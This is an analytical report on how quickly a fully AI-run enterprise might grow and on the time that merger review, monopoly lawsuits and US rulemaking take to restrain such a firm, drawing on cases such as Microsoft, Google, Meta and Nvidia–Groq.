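Suppose an enterprise produces 0.1% of an economy's output and doubles in size every four months. If the economy doubles every 12 months, the enterprise's share doubles every six months and would reach 100% after five years. If the economy grows at an ordinary 3% a year, this would take only about 40 months. The enterprise would have to slow down well before then, because it would run out of customers, workers and suppliers to take from others.

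The same formula works for a single market. If a firm started with a tenth of a market that grows by 3% a year, and kept doubling every four months, it would have the whole market in just over 13 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the market, unless it moved into others.

It is uncertain how many markets one firm could take over. The lower coordination costs that Wei Dai described would help it run many businesses at once. But a firm learns from its profits and losses whether its plans work, and a very large one may rely too much on its own predictions. *What fully automated firms will look like* therefore predicts much larger firms than today's, but not necessarily a single firm that runs everything.

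### The case for slow growth

Many economists expect AI to add little to growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares forecasts ranging from 0.12% a year, based on Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's contribution, to 30% or more, which Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks possible by the end of the decade. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes this gap largely to "weak links", the tasks that hold back production when everything else speeds up.

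Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a growth model around this idea. They assume that tasks complement each other, so unlimited output of one cannot make up for too little of another. As an illustration, suppose that output *Y* depends on ten tasks through

1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + … + 1/*Y*₁₀.

If people produce ten units of each of the ten tasks, *Y* is 1. If AI then produces unlimited amounts of nine tasks and people still produce ten units of the tenth, *Y* rises to only 10.

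Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. But if AI continues the historical pattern, they project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. Even in their extreme case, where the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth doesn't explode until around 2060. RAND, a US research institute, also found a fairly modest effect when it compared AI that only assists people with AI that fully replaces them. Full replacement added 3.8 percentage points to annual growth on average.

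*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. Binder adds that if only one task in 20 still needed people, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

The two sides disagree mainly about when full automation will arrive. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. Part 1 concedes that growth will probably be slow if full automation never happens.

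A single firm can grow quickly even if the sceptics are right about the economy. While it is small, it can hire people for the tasks its agents do badly, and it can choose a business with few such tasks. Even a tenfold limit allows more than three doublings. Anthropic's revenue has grown several hundredfold since early 2024, while the economy grew at an ordinary pace.

### Three growth scenarios

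Doubling times of 4, 12 and 24 months cover most of the range that seems plausible for a successful AI-run firm. The last column gives the return the firm would need to grow at each rate if it reinvested three-quarters of its profit and raised no outside money.

| Scenario | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Return needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 months | 8 times | 25% |
| Middle | 12 months | 2 times | 8% |
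| Slow | 24 months | 1.4 times | 4% |

In the fast scenario, the enterprise sells mainly software or other work done on computers, so it does not have to wait to build its own factories. Its agents are reliable, it can rent computing power as quickly as it grows, and it has some advantage that rivals cannot copy. It also earns an extraordinary return or, more likely, has investors who keep adding money. Anthropic grew slightly faster than the enterprise in this scenario during 2025, with human managers, so the rate is possible for a firm with billions in revenue. The enterprise could keep growing this fast for only a few years before it ran out of market share to take.

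The middle scenario could come about in two ways. In the first, a fully automated economy reinvests nearly everything, and the enterprise only has to keep its share. This requires robots that can do almost all physical work. In the second, the economy is ordinary, and the enterprise doubles every year mainly by taking business from others. This requires agents that manage about as well as the best human managers, and enough customers willing to switch.

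The slow scenario allows for more obstacles. Rivals with the same AI might halve the enterprise's return, or the enterprise might have to build factories and power plants as it grows. A fully automated economy would also double at about this rate if people consumed half its output, or if it ran on solar and nuclear power at today's costs. Tesla and Meta each grew at roughly this pace for seven years in an ordinary economy.

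## How long merger review takes

The growth scenarios above assume that an enterprise expands by buying its own equipment. It could grow faster by buying other companies, but regulators act earliest on this kind of growth, because most countries make companies wait for a review before completing a large merger.

### The United States

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large deal to notify both the FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ). *The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process* (Collins, 2026), a set of teaching notes from Georgetown University, gives the current thresholds. A deal worth $133.9 million or less needs no filing. For deals above that and up to $535.5 million, the parties must file only if they are large enough, which usually means that one has at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, they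 must file unless an exemption applies.

Merging companies wait 30 days after filing. One of the two agencies takes the case, usually contacts the companies within seven to ten days, and spends most of the remaining time interviewing their customers. If the agency needs slightly more time, the buyer can withdraw the filing and resubmit it within two business days, which starts a new 30-day period. Nearly all reviews end at this stage. A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return* reports that the agencies demanded more information in 41 of 2,006 notified deals in fiscal 2025, or about 2%.

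A second request is an agency's demand for internal documents, sales data and written answers from merging companies. It extends the waiting period until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. Compliance typically takes 8 to 30 weeks, and the agency can dispute that a company has complied. In 2005 the FTC told the video-rental chain Blockbuster that its response was deficient, although the response filled more than 1,900 boxes and had taken outside lawyers almost 16,000 hours. The FTC argued that the final 30 days had never begun, while Blockbuster argued that only a court could stop them from running. Collins, who represented Blockbuster, notes that the two sides settled before the court could decide.

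Thirty days is often too short to analyse so much material. Agencies therefore ask the parties for a timing agreement, a contract not to close the deal for a further period, typically 60 days. Most parties agree, because the agency would otherwise sue.

At the end of its review, the agency must close the case, settle or go to court. It can't block a merger on its own authority. According to the FTC, the parties may complete the merger once the waiting period ends unless a court order stops them. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) describes a recent case in which the FTC and several states sued on 2 December 2026 to stop Cintas from buying UniFirst for $5.5 billion, two months after both companies certified that they had complied.

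An AI-run enterprise could probably shorten the slowest step, which is assembling documents. Its agents might do in days what takes a company's lawyers months. The agency would then need its own AI to read all the documents in 30 days, or a timing agreement for more time, which the enterprise could refuse.

US filings also contain less than they did a year ago. In February 2025 the agencies introduced an expanded form, which required companies to describe where their businesses compete, who their largest customers are and why they want to merge. The FTC estimated that the form would take 105 hours on average to complete, compared with 37 for the old one. A federal court in Texas struck down the new form on 12 February 2026, holding that the FTC had not shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed the costs. When an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling on 19 March, the FTC went back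 to the old form immediately, according to Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay*. The appeal is on hold until 31 December while the agencies consider a replacement. They had not proposed one by 7 August.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, much of the delay comes before formal notification, while companies discuss a draft filing with the Commission. These talks have no legal time limit. After notification, the Commission has 25 working days for Phase I, or 35 if the companies offer concessions such as selling a factory. If it still has serious doubts, it opens Phase II, which lasts 90 working days and can be extended to 125. It can pause the deadline when companies fail to supply information. If the Commission misses a deadline, the law treats the merger as approved, so it has good reason to do as much work as possible before notification.

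The law firm Dechert tracks how long significant merger investigations take. Its *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) found that the Commission concluded only two Phase II cases in 2025. On average, the companies spent 8.4 months in talks before notification and 7.1 months in formal review. The Commission paused the review deadline in both cases and eventually cleared both deals without conditions.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has 40 working days for Phase 1 and 24 weeks for Phase 2, which it can extend by eight weeks. It can also stop the clock while it waits for information. Companies generally don't have to notify the CMA, but it looks for unreported deals and can investigate them even after they close. During an investigation, it can order the companies to keep the businesses separate.

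American Express Global Business Travel agreed to buy a rival travel agency, CWT, in March 2024. The CMA opened Phase 1 in June and Phase 2 in August, and provisionally found in November that the deal would harm competition. It reversed that finding in February 2025 and cleared the deal on 6 March. The formal review took about nine months, and the decision came about a year after the agreement.

### How long in-depth reviews take

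Review of a merger that raises no concerns usually takes about a month. A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane?* reports that unconditional first-phase clearances took an average of 18 working days in 2025 across the jurisdictions it surveyed. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) shows much longer averages for difficult cases, though they fell in early 2026. The measured times below run from the deal's announcement to the authority's decision.

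| Review | Time set by law | Measured, 2025 | Measured, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, in-depth | 30 days, plus 30 days after compliance | 12.3 months | 9.9 months |
| EU, Phase I with concessions | 35 working days (7 weeks) | 11.9 months | 7.8 months (two cases) |
| EU, Phase II | 115 to 150 working days (5 to 7 months) | 15.5 months (two cases) | – |
| UK, Phase 2 | 32 to 40 weeks (7 to 9 months), including Phase 1 | 12 months (CWT only) | – |

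Dechert's US figures cover only investigations with a public outcome. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) also counts investigations that an agency dropped without a statement. Its average for the first half of 2026 is 9.1 months, with 8.0 at the DOJ and 10.4 at the FTC. Reviews have become faster, but they still take longer than in 2011, when Dechert's average was 7.1 months.

A lawsuit adds time. The two US merger cases filed in 2025 that reached a court decision that year took 204 days on average. Dechert advises companies that want the option of fighting in court to allow 16 to 22 months in total.

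### Who pays for the delay

A slow review mostly hurts the merging companies, because they usually cannot complete the deal until it ends. When companies must notify regulators of a merger, the enforcement lag is close to zero because the law stops the deal before anyone has shown that it would do harm. A firm accused of monopolization, by contrast, can usually carry on as before until a court rules against it.

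Delay can end a deal without the regulator having to show that the merger is unlawful. In December 2025, the data company Verisk gave up its $2.35 billion purchase of AccuLynx, a software firm, because the FTC had not finished its review by the contract's deadline.

When Congress wrote the HSR Act, it removed a provision for an automatic stay because delays of many months might effectively kill most mergers. Representative Peter Rodino, one of the act's sponsors, said that long delays should be rare. The act still made companies wait before merging, because separating them afterward is difficult and may not work.

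A company could ignore the rule and close a merger early. The maximum penalty is $53,088 a day, or about $19.4 million a year, which is about 0.1% of the price of a $20 billion company. Fines can be much larger when there are several violations. Robinson reports that the investment firm KKR faces a proposed penalty of $250 million over its filings. The agencies can also sue to undo a merger that has closed.

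A pending review delays the purchase, but the buyer can still grow in other ways. A firm that doubles in size every four months would be eight times as large after a year-long review, even if the authority then blocked the deal.

### What merger review misses

AI-run enterprises are unusual because they can grow by renting computers and copying their agents. Merger review does not cover this growth, since there is no acquisition to report to regulators.

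Buyers also don't have to report small purchases. An enterprise could buy ten companies from ten unrelated owners for $100 million each, $1 billion in total, without filing once. AI agents could make this easier by finding and assessing many small targets cheaply. US agencies may challenge unreported deals, but they have to find out about them first. The FTC's *FY 2025 HSR Annual Report* says the vast majority of merger enforcement concerns reported deals.

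The EU has had trouble reviewing small deals too. From 2021 the Commission let member states refer deals that fell below both its thresholds and their own, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that it could not accept such referrals. Twelve European countries can now call in such deals themselves. Italy used this power to call in the chip maker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli AI start-up, and referred it to the Commission, which cleared it in December 2024. Nvidia is challenging the referral in court, so this route may be closed too.

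A company can also get most of what it wants from a start-up without buying it. In a licence-and-hire deal, it recruits the founders and main engineers and pays for a licence to the technology, while the start-up continues to exist. The HSR Act covers purchases of voting shares and assets. An exclusive licence counts as an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally does not, and neither does hiring people. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) says that nobody has settled whether combining a non-exclusive licence with hiring amounts to buying assets.

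The largest example is Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it would license Groq's technology and hire its leaders. The price was about 150 times the US filing threshold, but the deal did not trigger a filing. In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency had begun to examine whether companies must report such deals or had designed them to avoid review. In February, senators asked both agencies to investigate several of these deals. By mid-2026, neither agency had taken enforcement action against any such deal.

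European authorities have looked more closely at partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, but the result has been the same. Malloch, Green and Rudra, lawyers at Linklaters, report that all the UK and EU merger reviews of such partnerships ended in unconditional clearance. The Commission also lost its chance to review Microsoft's deal with the AI start-up Inflection, because the member states withdrew their referral after the 2024 ruling.

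An AI-run firm might not need to hire anyone. If a rival consisted mostly of software agents and data, a non-exclusive licence to copy them could give the firm nearly everything of value.

### The complaint that review is too slow for small AI firms

ACT's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a position paper from an industry association for small technology firms, argues that delay does serious harm even when the authority approves the deal. A leading AI product may be out of date within months. Many start-ups can't afford to train large models alone, so they need a partner or a buyer before their advantage disappears. Investors also depend on takeovers, which account for more than 90% of the sales and stock-market listings through which they get their money back, according to a study published by another industry association.

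The need for speed is plausible, but ACT offers little evidence that reviews have harmed AI firms. Its detailed cases of harm concern a cancer test, software for contractors and business travel. It also lists several AI and data takeovers, but as examples of useful deals, not of harm from delay. ACT blames the CMA for the CWT deal taking more than a year to close, but the deal closed six months after the CMA cleared it, and the DOJ had also filed a lawsuit, which it later dropped. Many small start-ups sell for less than the filing threshold, and only about one in fifty notified deals receives a second request.

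US enforcers largely accept that lawful mergers should be cleared quickly. In May 2025, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote that when a merger is lawful, the agency "must get out of the way quickly". The following month, DOJ official Bill Rinner said the department's mission was to stop the handful of harmful mergers, not to deter mergers in general. Review times have since fallen, and the DOJ now offers a faster process in which companies first hand over the documents most likely to settle the case. About five weeks later, the DOJ decides whether to close the investigation, narrow it or continue.

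ACT wants Congress to go further and set deadlines for completing second requests. If companies could close their deal once a deadline passed, a start-up that needs a buyer would benefit, but so would an AI-run enterprise buying up its rivals. The agency's own delays would then put it at a disadvantage, as they already do in a monopoly case.

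## How long antitrust lawsuits take

Length matters more in a monopoly case than in a merger review, because the firm is usually free to continue its conduct until it loses. An interim order, such as Italy's against Meta over WhatsApp, can restrain the firm sooner.

In the United States, an antitrust agency first investigates by demanding documents and interviewing rivals and customers. If officials conclude that the firm broke the law, they file a complaint in court. Both sides then collect evidence from each other and from outsiders, a stage called discovery. After a trial, the judge rules on liability, meaning whether the firm broke the law. If it did, the judge holds further hearings to choose a remedy, such as a ban on certain contracts or the sale of a division. Either side can appeal, and the appeals court can send part of the case back to be heard again.

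The European Commission both investigates a firm and decides the case. It sets out its charges in a statement of objections, and the firm can reply in writing and at a hearing. The Commission then issues a decision that can include both a fine and an order to change. Courts become involved only if the firm appeals.

### Four cases, stage by stage

In *United States v. Microsoft*, the DOJ and a group of states accused Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, mainly by undermining the Netscape browser. In *United States v. Google*, the DOJ and a group of states accused Google of paying phone makers and browser developers to make its search engine the default. The FTC accused Meta of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to remove them as rivals. In the Google Shopping case, the European Commission found that Google had placed its own price-comparison service at the top of its search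 results and pushed rival services down.

| Stage | Microsoft | Google search | Meta | Google Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation begins | 1996 | mid-2019 | mid-2019 | November 2010 |
| Complaint or statement of objections | May 1998 | October 2020 | December 2020 | April 2015 |
| Evidence-gathering | 5 months | 35 months | 52 months | mostly before the charges |
| Trial begins | October 1998 | September 2023 | April 2025 | no trial |
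| Liability ruling | April 2000 | August 2024 | November 2025 (Meta won) | June 2017 |
| First lasting remedy | November 2002 | September 2025 | none | September 2017 |
| First appeal decided | June 2001 | pending | pending | November 2021 |
| Final appeal decided | June 2004 | – | – | September 2024 |

The three cases that the authorities won took roughly six to seven years from the start of the investigation to the first lasting remedy, but for different reasons. Microsoft went to trial quickly but successfully appealed against the first remedy. Evidence-gathering in the Google search case took almost three years, and the Commission investigated Google Shopping for more than four years before it issued charges.

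The enforcement lag is even longer, because it includes the time between the start of the conduct and the start of the investigation. The Commission found that Google had favoured its own shopping service in Germany and the UK since January 2008, nearly ten years before Google had to stop. Meta bought Instagram in 2012, and 14 years later no order in the FTC's case binds the company.

The three US cases took an average of about three and a half years to get from complaint to liability ruling. That average isn't a reliable guide to monopoly cases in general, because these defendants could afford to contest every step, whereas smaller firms have more reason to settle. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, takes about a year to decide an appeal after a party gives notice.

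By December 2026, the Microsoft and Google Shopping cases were over and the other two were before the D.C. Circuit. In the search case, Google filed notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked for a pause in the ruling against it. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports that the DOJ and the states appealed on 3 February because they wanted a stronger remedy. The court had not scheduled oral argument when the DOJ filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked to argue as early as 9 December. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027, more than six years after the complaint.

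The FTC gave notice in January 2026 that it was appealing its loss to Meta. In August, Meta asked the court to uphold its victory, and in October the FTC was still pressing to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

### Why the cases take so long

A court has to define a market before it can decide whether a firm has a monopoly in it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the Meta case devotes most of its 89 pages to this question. The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, in a market for "personal social networking", while Meta argued that they also competed with TikTok and YouTube.

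In 2021, Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Facebook because it asserted that the company had a monopoly without giving enough facts to support the claim. The FTC filed a more detailed version, which he allowed to proceed in 2022. In 2024, he largely rejected requests from both sides to decide the case without a trial, and warned the FTC that it faced hard questions.

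Because the apps are free, Boasberg could not measure market share by sales. He chose the time people spend on each app as the best single measure, and also checked the number of users. Meta had about 30% of the time spent if the market included TikTok and YouTube. Without YouTube, Meta had 54% by the FTC expert's estimate and 42% by data Meta ordinarily uses. All of these shares were too low to show monopoly power. Boasberg cited an earlier ruling, which said that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power in a firm with less than 75% of a market. Lower courts have generally required at least 65% to 80%.

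An AI-run enterprise could be even harder to place in a market. If its agents redesigned its products every few weeks, the evidence about what competed with them would go out of date during discovery. If it sold dozens of different services, the government might have to define a market for each one.

Both sides also hire economists, who often disagree about what the evidence means. The Meta trial lasted more than six weeks and involved thousands of documents. The FTC relied partly on Meta's high profits as evidence of monopoly power. Boasberg answered that high profits can also come from good management, unusual efficiency or risky investments that succeed, and that the FTC's experts had not ruled these out. A court might be suspicious of an AI-run enterprise that earned 25% a month, as in the fast scenario without outside money, but the enterprise could argue, perhaps correctly, that it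 was just very efficient.

Some of the delay comes from the defendant's rights. In the EU, a firm has the right to see the evidence against it and answer every charge before the Commission decides. In the Google Shopping case, the Commission also spent much of 2013 and 2014 discussing three sets of changes Google offered, but accepted none of them. It issued charges in 2015 and added to them in 2016, which gave Google more to answer.

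The Microsoft case shows what can happen when a court skips such protections. The judge ordered Microsoft to split in two only two months after finding it liable, without a hearing on the remedy, and he had talked privately to reporters about the case. In 2001, the D.C. Circuit upheld the main finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it threw out the break-up and gave the case to another judge. The DOJ then dropped its demand for a break-up and settled. The new judge approved most of the settlement in November 2002, 29 months after the original order. A hearing of a few weeks in 2000 might have saved some of that time, though Microsoft would have appealed anyway.

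The Microsoft case shows that a large monopoly lawsuit can reach trial quickly. The trial began five months after the complaint, partly because the judge limited each side to 12 main witnesses and took their direct testimony in writing. Meta's trial began 52 months after the complaint. The judge's timetable therefore makes a big difference, although few judges can set aside months for one case at short notice. A ruling can also take months after the evidence has been presented. Google's trial began in September 2023, and the parties finished presenting evidence that November. Closing arguments followed in May 2024, and the ruling came that August.

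Appeals add further delay. Google filed its opening brief four months after giving notice of its appeal, and the government replied two months later. Dozens of outside companies (including Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI), economists and law professors also filed briefs. AI could help each side write its briefs in hours, but three judges would still have to read them and agree on a decision.

The pace of technology adds to these problems. In a March report by MLex (2026), FTC commissioner Mark Meador says the argument that innovation moves too fast for antitrust enforcement to help has some force as a reason to give agencies more money and remove obstacles to proving their cases, but not as a reason to stop enforcing the law. More money would probably shorten investigations, but it would do less to speed up discovery and appeals, which depend largely on the court.

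### How the market changed during the Meta case

When the FTC sued Meta in December 2020, TikTok had been available in the United States for two years. By the start of 2025, more than 170 million Americans were using it each month. Meta responded by showing more short videos from strangers on Facebook and Instagram. Content from friends now accounts for only 17% of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7% of the time they spend on Instagram. Judge Boasberg did not mention TikTok in his 2021 and 2022 opinions on whether to dismiss the case, but in his final opinion he called it Meta's fiercest rival.

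The delay also produced new evidence from two events that happened after the FTC filed its complaint. Meta's apps stopped working for several hours in October 2021, and TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025. Boasberg used both events to examine which apps people turned to when they couldn't use their usual one.

These changes decided the case because the FTC sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek an injunction when a firm "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg read the present tense literally, so the FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the verdict. Proof of a past monopoly would not be enough. He accepted that a law against the lingering effects of past violations might be sensible, but Congress had not written one. Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* quotes his statement that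 personal social networking may have been a separate market in 2012, 2014 or 2020.

Some critics see this as the result of enforcers acting too late. The Oman Observer's *Antitrust delayed is antitrust denied*, a 2025 commentary, points out that Facebook's emails described plans to copy, buy or neutralise rivals. The emails were unusually strong evidence, but by the time of the trial the market they described no longer existed. The commentary argues that TikTok's success does not disprove Facebook's earlier dominance, because TikTok's owner had to spend enormous sums to win users and was once among the largest buyers of ads on Facebook. It also argues that the FTC should have challenged the Instagram purchase when Facebook proposed it, because mergers are hard to judge afterward, when a court has to imagine how the acquired company would have developed on its own.

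Texas, 27 other states and the District of Columbia argue in the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia, Delaware, Florida* (2026) that judging monopoly power at the time of the verdict gives a defendant a reason to delay the trial. The states want courts to judge liability by the facts at the time the government sues, then choose a remedy that suits the market after the trial. They cite decisions from six federal appeals courts that assessed market power using evidence from before or around the time of the complaint. Those cases arose under a different statute with similar requirements, and one question for the D.C. Circuit is whether the comparison holds.

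Others think competition solved the problem. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026), from a pro-business legal group, points out that the FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and accuses the agency of "regulator's remorse". On this view, TikTok curbed Meta's power sooner than a court could. Boasberg's findings partly support this view. Meta's share of a market that includes TikTok but not YouTube fell from an estimated 58% in 2022 to 54% in 2025, and he found that Meta's apps had continuously improved. If the FTC had won a break-up in 2021, it might have weakened Meta when a strong rival was already doing so.

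The ruling doesn't settle which reading is right, because Boasberg did not decide whether Meta used to have a monopoly. If it did, TikTok's arrival did not help the users and advertisers who had lacked a choice in the six years after the Instagram purchase. TikTok's owner could also afford to spend heavily to enter the market, which few challengers can do. But nobody can show that an independent Instagram would have given people something better. On either reading, the lawsuit itself did not restrain Meta. If the FTC wins its appeal, the district court would probably still have to decide whether Meta had a monopoly in 2020, and the case could continue for years.

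Judging market power at the time of the verdict could help the government when the firm is growing fast. Meta gained from delay because its share was falling. A firm that controlled 30% of a market when the agency sued and 80% at trial would be in a worse legal position, but it would also be much larger, and some of its rivals might have closed.

### Officials who think they waited too long

David Lawrence, policy director of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, said in a personal capacity in March 2026 that there was wide agreement that "we probably waited too long" with Web 2.0, the internet services built around users' content. MLex reports that he named the 30% commission on app sales as one harm from waiting, because it reduced the incentive to develop apps. He also wanted enforcers to watch the AI market sooner. For example, someone can now have Anthropic's Claude ask Google's Gemini to do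 research, but a leading AI company might block such combinations to keep customers to itself.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has admitted that antitrust cases are slow, but he still prefers ex post enforcement to ex ante rules. In *Competition in the 21st Century*, Ferguson (2025) said that the Meta case took more than five years to get from the start of the investigation to trial. He compared ex post enforcement to a scalpel and ex ante rules to a "sledgehammer", arguing that rules can stop new ideas and that powerful firms often shape them to keep rivals out. He made these remarks six months before the FTC lost the Meta case, but the agency has appealed, which suggests that it still thinks a court can fix the problem.

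Lawrence's remarks are better evidence that enforcers acted late than that earlier action would have worked. Officials who regret waiting now know which firms became dominant, but in 2012 they had to judge Instagram when it was a two-year-old photo app. If they had been equally suspicious of every small app, they might have blocked many harmless purchases. The difficulty of prediction only partly explains the delay, however. By the time the FTC sued in 2020, Facebook had owned Instagram for eight years, and people had publicly debated Facebook's power for much of that time.

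### Whether late remedies still help

The 2002 settlement required Microsoft to let computer makers promote rival software and to share technical information that other companies needed to make their programs work with Windows. It came too late for Netscape, which by then had lost most of its users and belonged to AOL. Windows remained dominant on personal computers. *Antitrust delayed is antitrust denied* credits the case with stopping Microsoft from extending its monopoly to browsers and online applications, which left room for the next generation of companies. This is plausible, but Microsoft might have failed to control the internet even without the lawsuit. The case may have had some of its effect before the settlement, since a company on trial has reason to be careful about how it treats new rivals.

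The Google search remedy also does more for competition in generative AI than in search. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google had paid tens of billions of dollars a year to be the exclusive default search engine. The 2025 ruling banned exclusive deals and required Google to share some of its search data with competitors. It also covers some generative AI products, which barely existed when the government sued. A 2021 ruling would probably have left them out. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) reports that the remedies last six years and have already begun to change how Google operates.

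But the court let Google keep its Chrome browser and continue paying to be the default search engine, as long as the deals are not exclusive. It thought new competition from AI chatbots made a strong remedy less necessary. The states answer that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The DOJ has warned the appeals court that "a competitive window may close" if Google can keep using its monopoly profits this way (MLex, 2026). Google and the government are also still arguing about what the existing remedy requires, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

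In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in the Google Shopping case and gave it 90 days to comply. Google had to meet that deadline even though its appeals continued for another seven years. It let rival shopping services bid for places in the box at the top of its results, but many complained that this brought back little of the traffic they had lost. The case had more influence as a precedent. The EU's Digital Markets Act now prohibits gatekeepers from ranking their own services above those of rivals. In November 2025, a Berlin court also ordered Google to pay about €572 million in damages to two price-comparison companies. Such compensation can help companies that survived but is little use to those that closed years earlier.

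US courts can break up companies, as they did with Standard Oil in 1911, but late cases have not led to the break-up of a large technology company. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the DOJ and FTC recently sought three break-ups and won none, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. Judges have been more willing to restrict a firm's contracts and make it share data. Such orders could limit how an AI-run firm treats its rivals, but the firm would keep the money, customers and computing power it gained during the case.

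## How long rules and laws take

A rule restrains every firm that meets its criteria, so the government doesn't have to win a separate monopoly case against each one. But it has to write the rule first. In the United States, Congress often passes a broad statute and leaves an agency to fill in the details, so a new restriction may have to go through two slow processes.

### How a US agency makes a rule

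Most federal rules go through a procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency studies the problem and drafts a proposal. If the rule is important enough, White House officials review the draft. The agency then publishes the proposal and invites public comments. It revises the text, often sends it back to the White House, and publishes the final rule. According to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, a rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. A major rule, meaning one with a large effect on the economy, has to wait 60 days. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down.

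The research behind a rule can take years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, must show that a hazard poses a significant risk and that each affected industry can afford to control it. Its staff visit workplaces to gather evidence, but usually only with the employer's permission. Designing an industry survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year. Consulting panels of small businesses adds about eight months.

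GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) measured how long OSHA took to produce 58 significant standards between 1981 and 2010. The average was seven years and nine months, including about three years and three months after OSHA published its proposal. A standard for scaffolds on building sites took 19 years. The fastest took 15 months and set exposure limits for hundreds of air contaminants at once, but a court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk.

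Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and OSHA finished those in 55 months on average, about half the time it took for the others. Extra staff can also speed it up. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 people from its standards office, instead of the usual five, on a rule about muscle and joint injuries. It issued the final rule a year after the proposal, but neglected other standards in the meantime, and Congress then cancelled the rule.

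OSHA is slower than most agencies, taking about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). Across the whole government, economically significant rules take an average of 2.4 years, rising to 3.8 years for those finished in 2016, according to *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation. Public Citizen starts counting when an agency first lists a rule on its public agenda, so the average may leave out time spent on earlier study. The think tank American Action Forum objects that the average is too high because Public Citizen left out rules that agencies finished before listing them, of which there had been at least 22 since 2005. Two to four years still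 seems a reasonable guess for an important rule.

AI could shorten the study and drafting of a rule and help officials read the comments, which sometimes number more than 100,000. The other steps would still take months. White House review typically takes about two and a half months (Crews 2026, *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*), and a rule may need it twice. Agencies usually allow 60 days for comments on important rules, and a major rule then takes effect after another 60 days. Even if an agency did all its own work instantly, a major rule that needed two reviews would still take about nine months.

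A court can then overturn the rule, as one did with the FTC's expanded merger form. The FTC proposed the form in June 2023 and took about 19 months to make the rule, which was in force for 12 months.

### Emergency rules

An agency can skip the proposal if it finds "good cause", meaning that the usual procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It can then publish an interim final rule, which may take effect immediately, and collect comments afterwards. GAO counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, of which 128 were issued without a proposal. Of those 128, 55 responded to the COVID-19 pandemic, and 30 of the 55 set the terms of a loan programme for small businesses, which firms have much less reason to fight than limits on their growth.

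Some interim rules restrain businesses. In December 2020 Congress passed the No Surprises Act, which protects patients from unexpected medical bills. The protections were due to start in January 2022, and federal agencies published an interim final rule on 13 July 2021. They said the full procedure might have finished by January but would have left insurers and hospitals too little time to prepare. Patients still waited about a year after Congress acted, though Congress had chosen the starting date.

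OSHA can also issue emergency standards, but the legal test is stricter. It must show that workers face "grave danger" from a hazard and that an emergency standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect on publication, but OSHA has to replace it within six months with a permanent one, which normally takes years to issue. OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down at least part of five.

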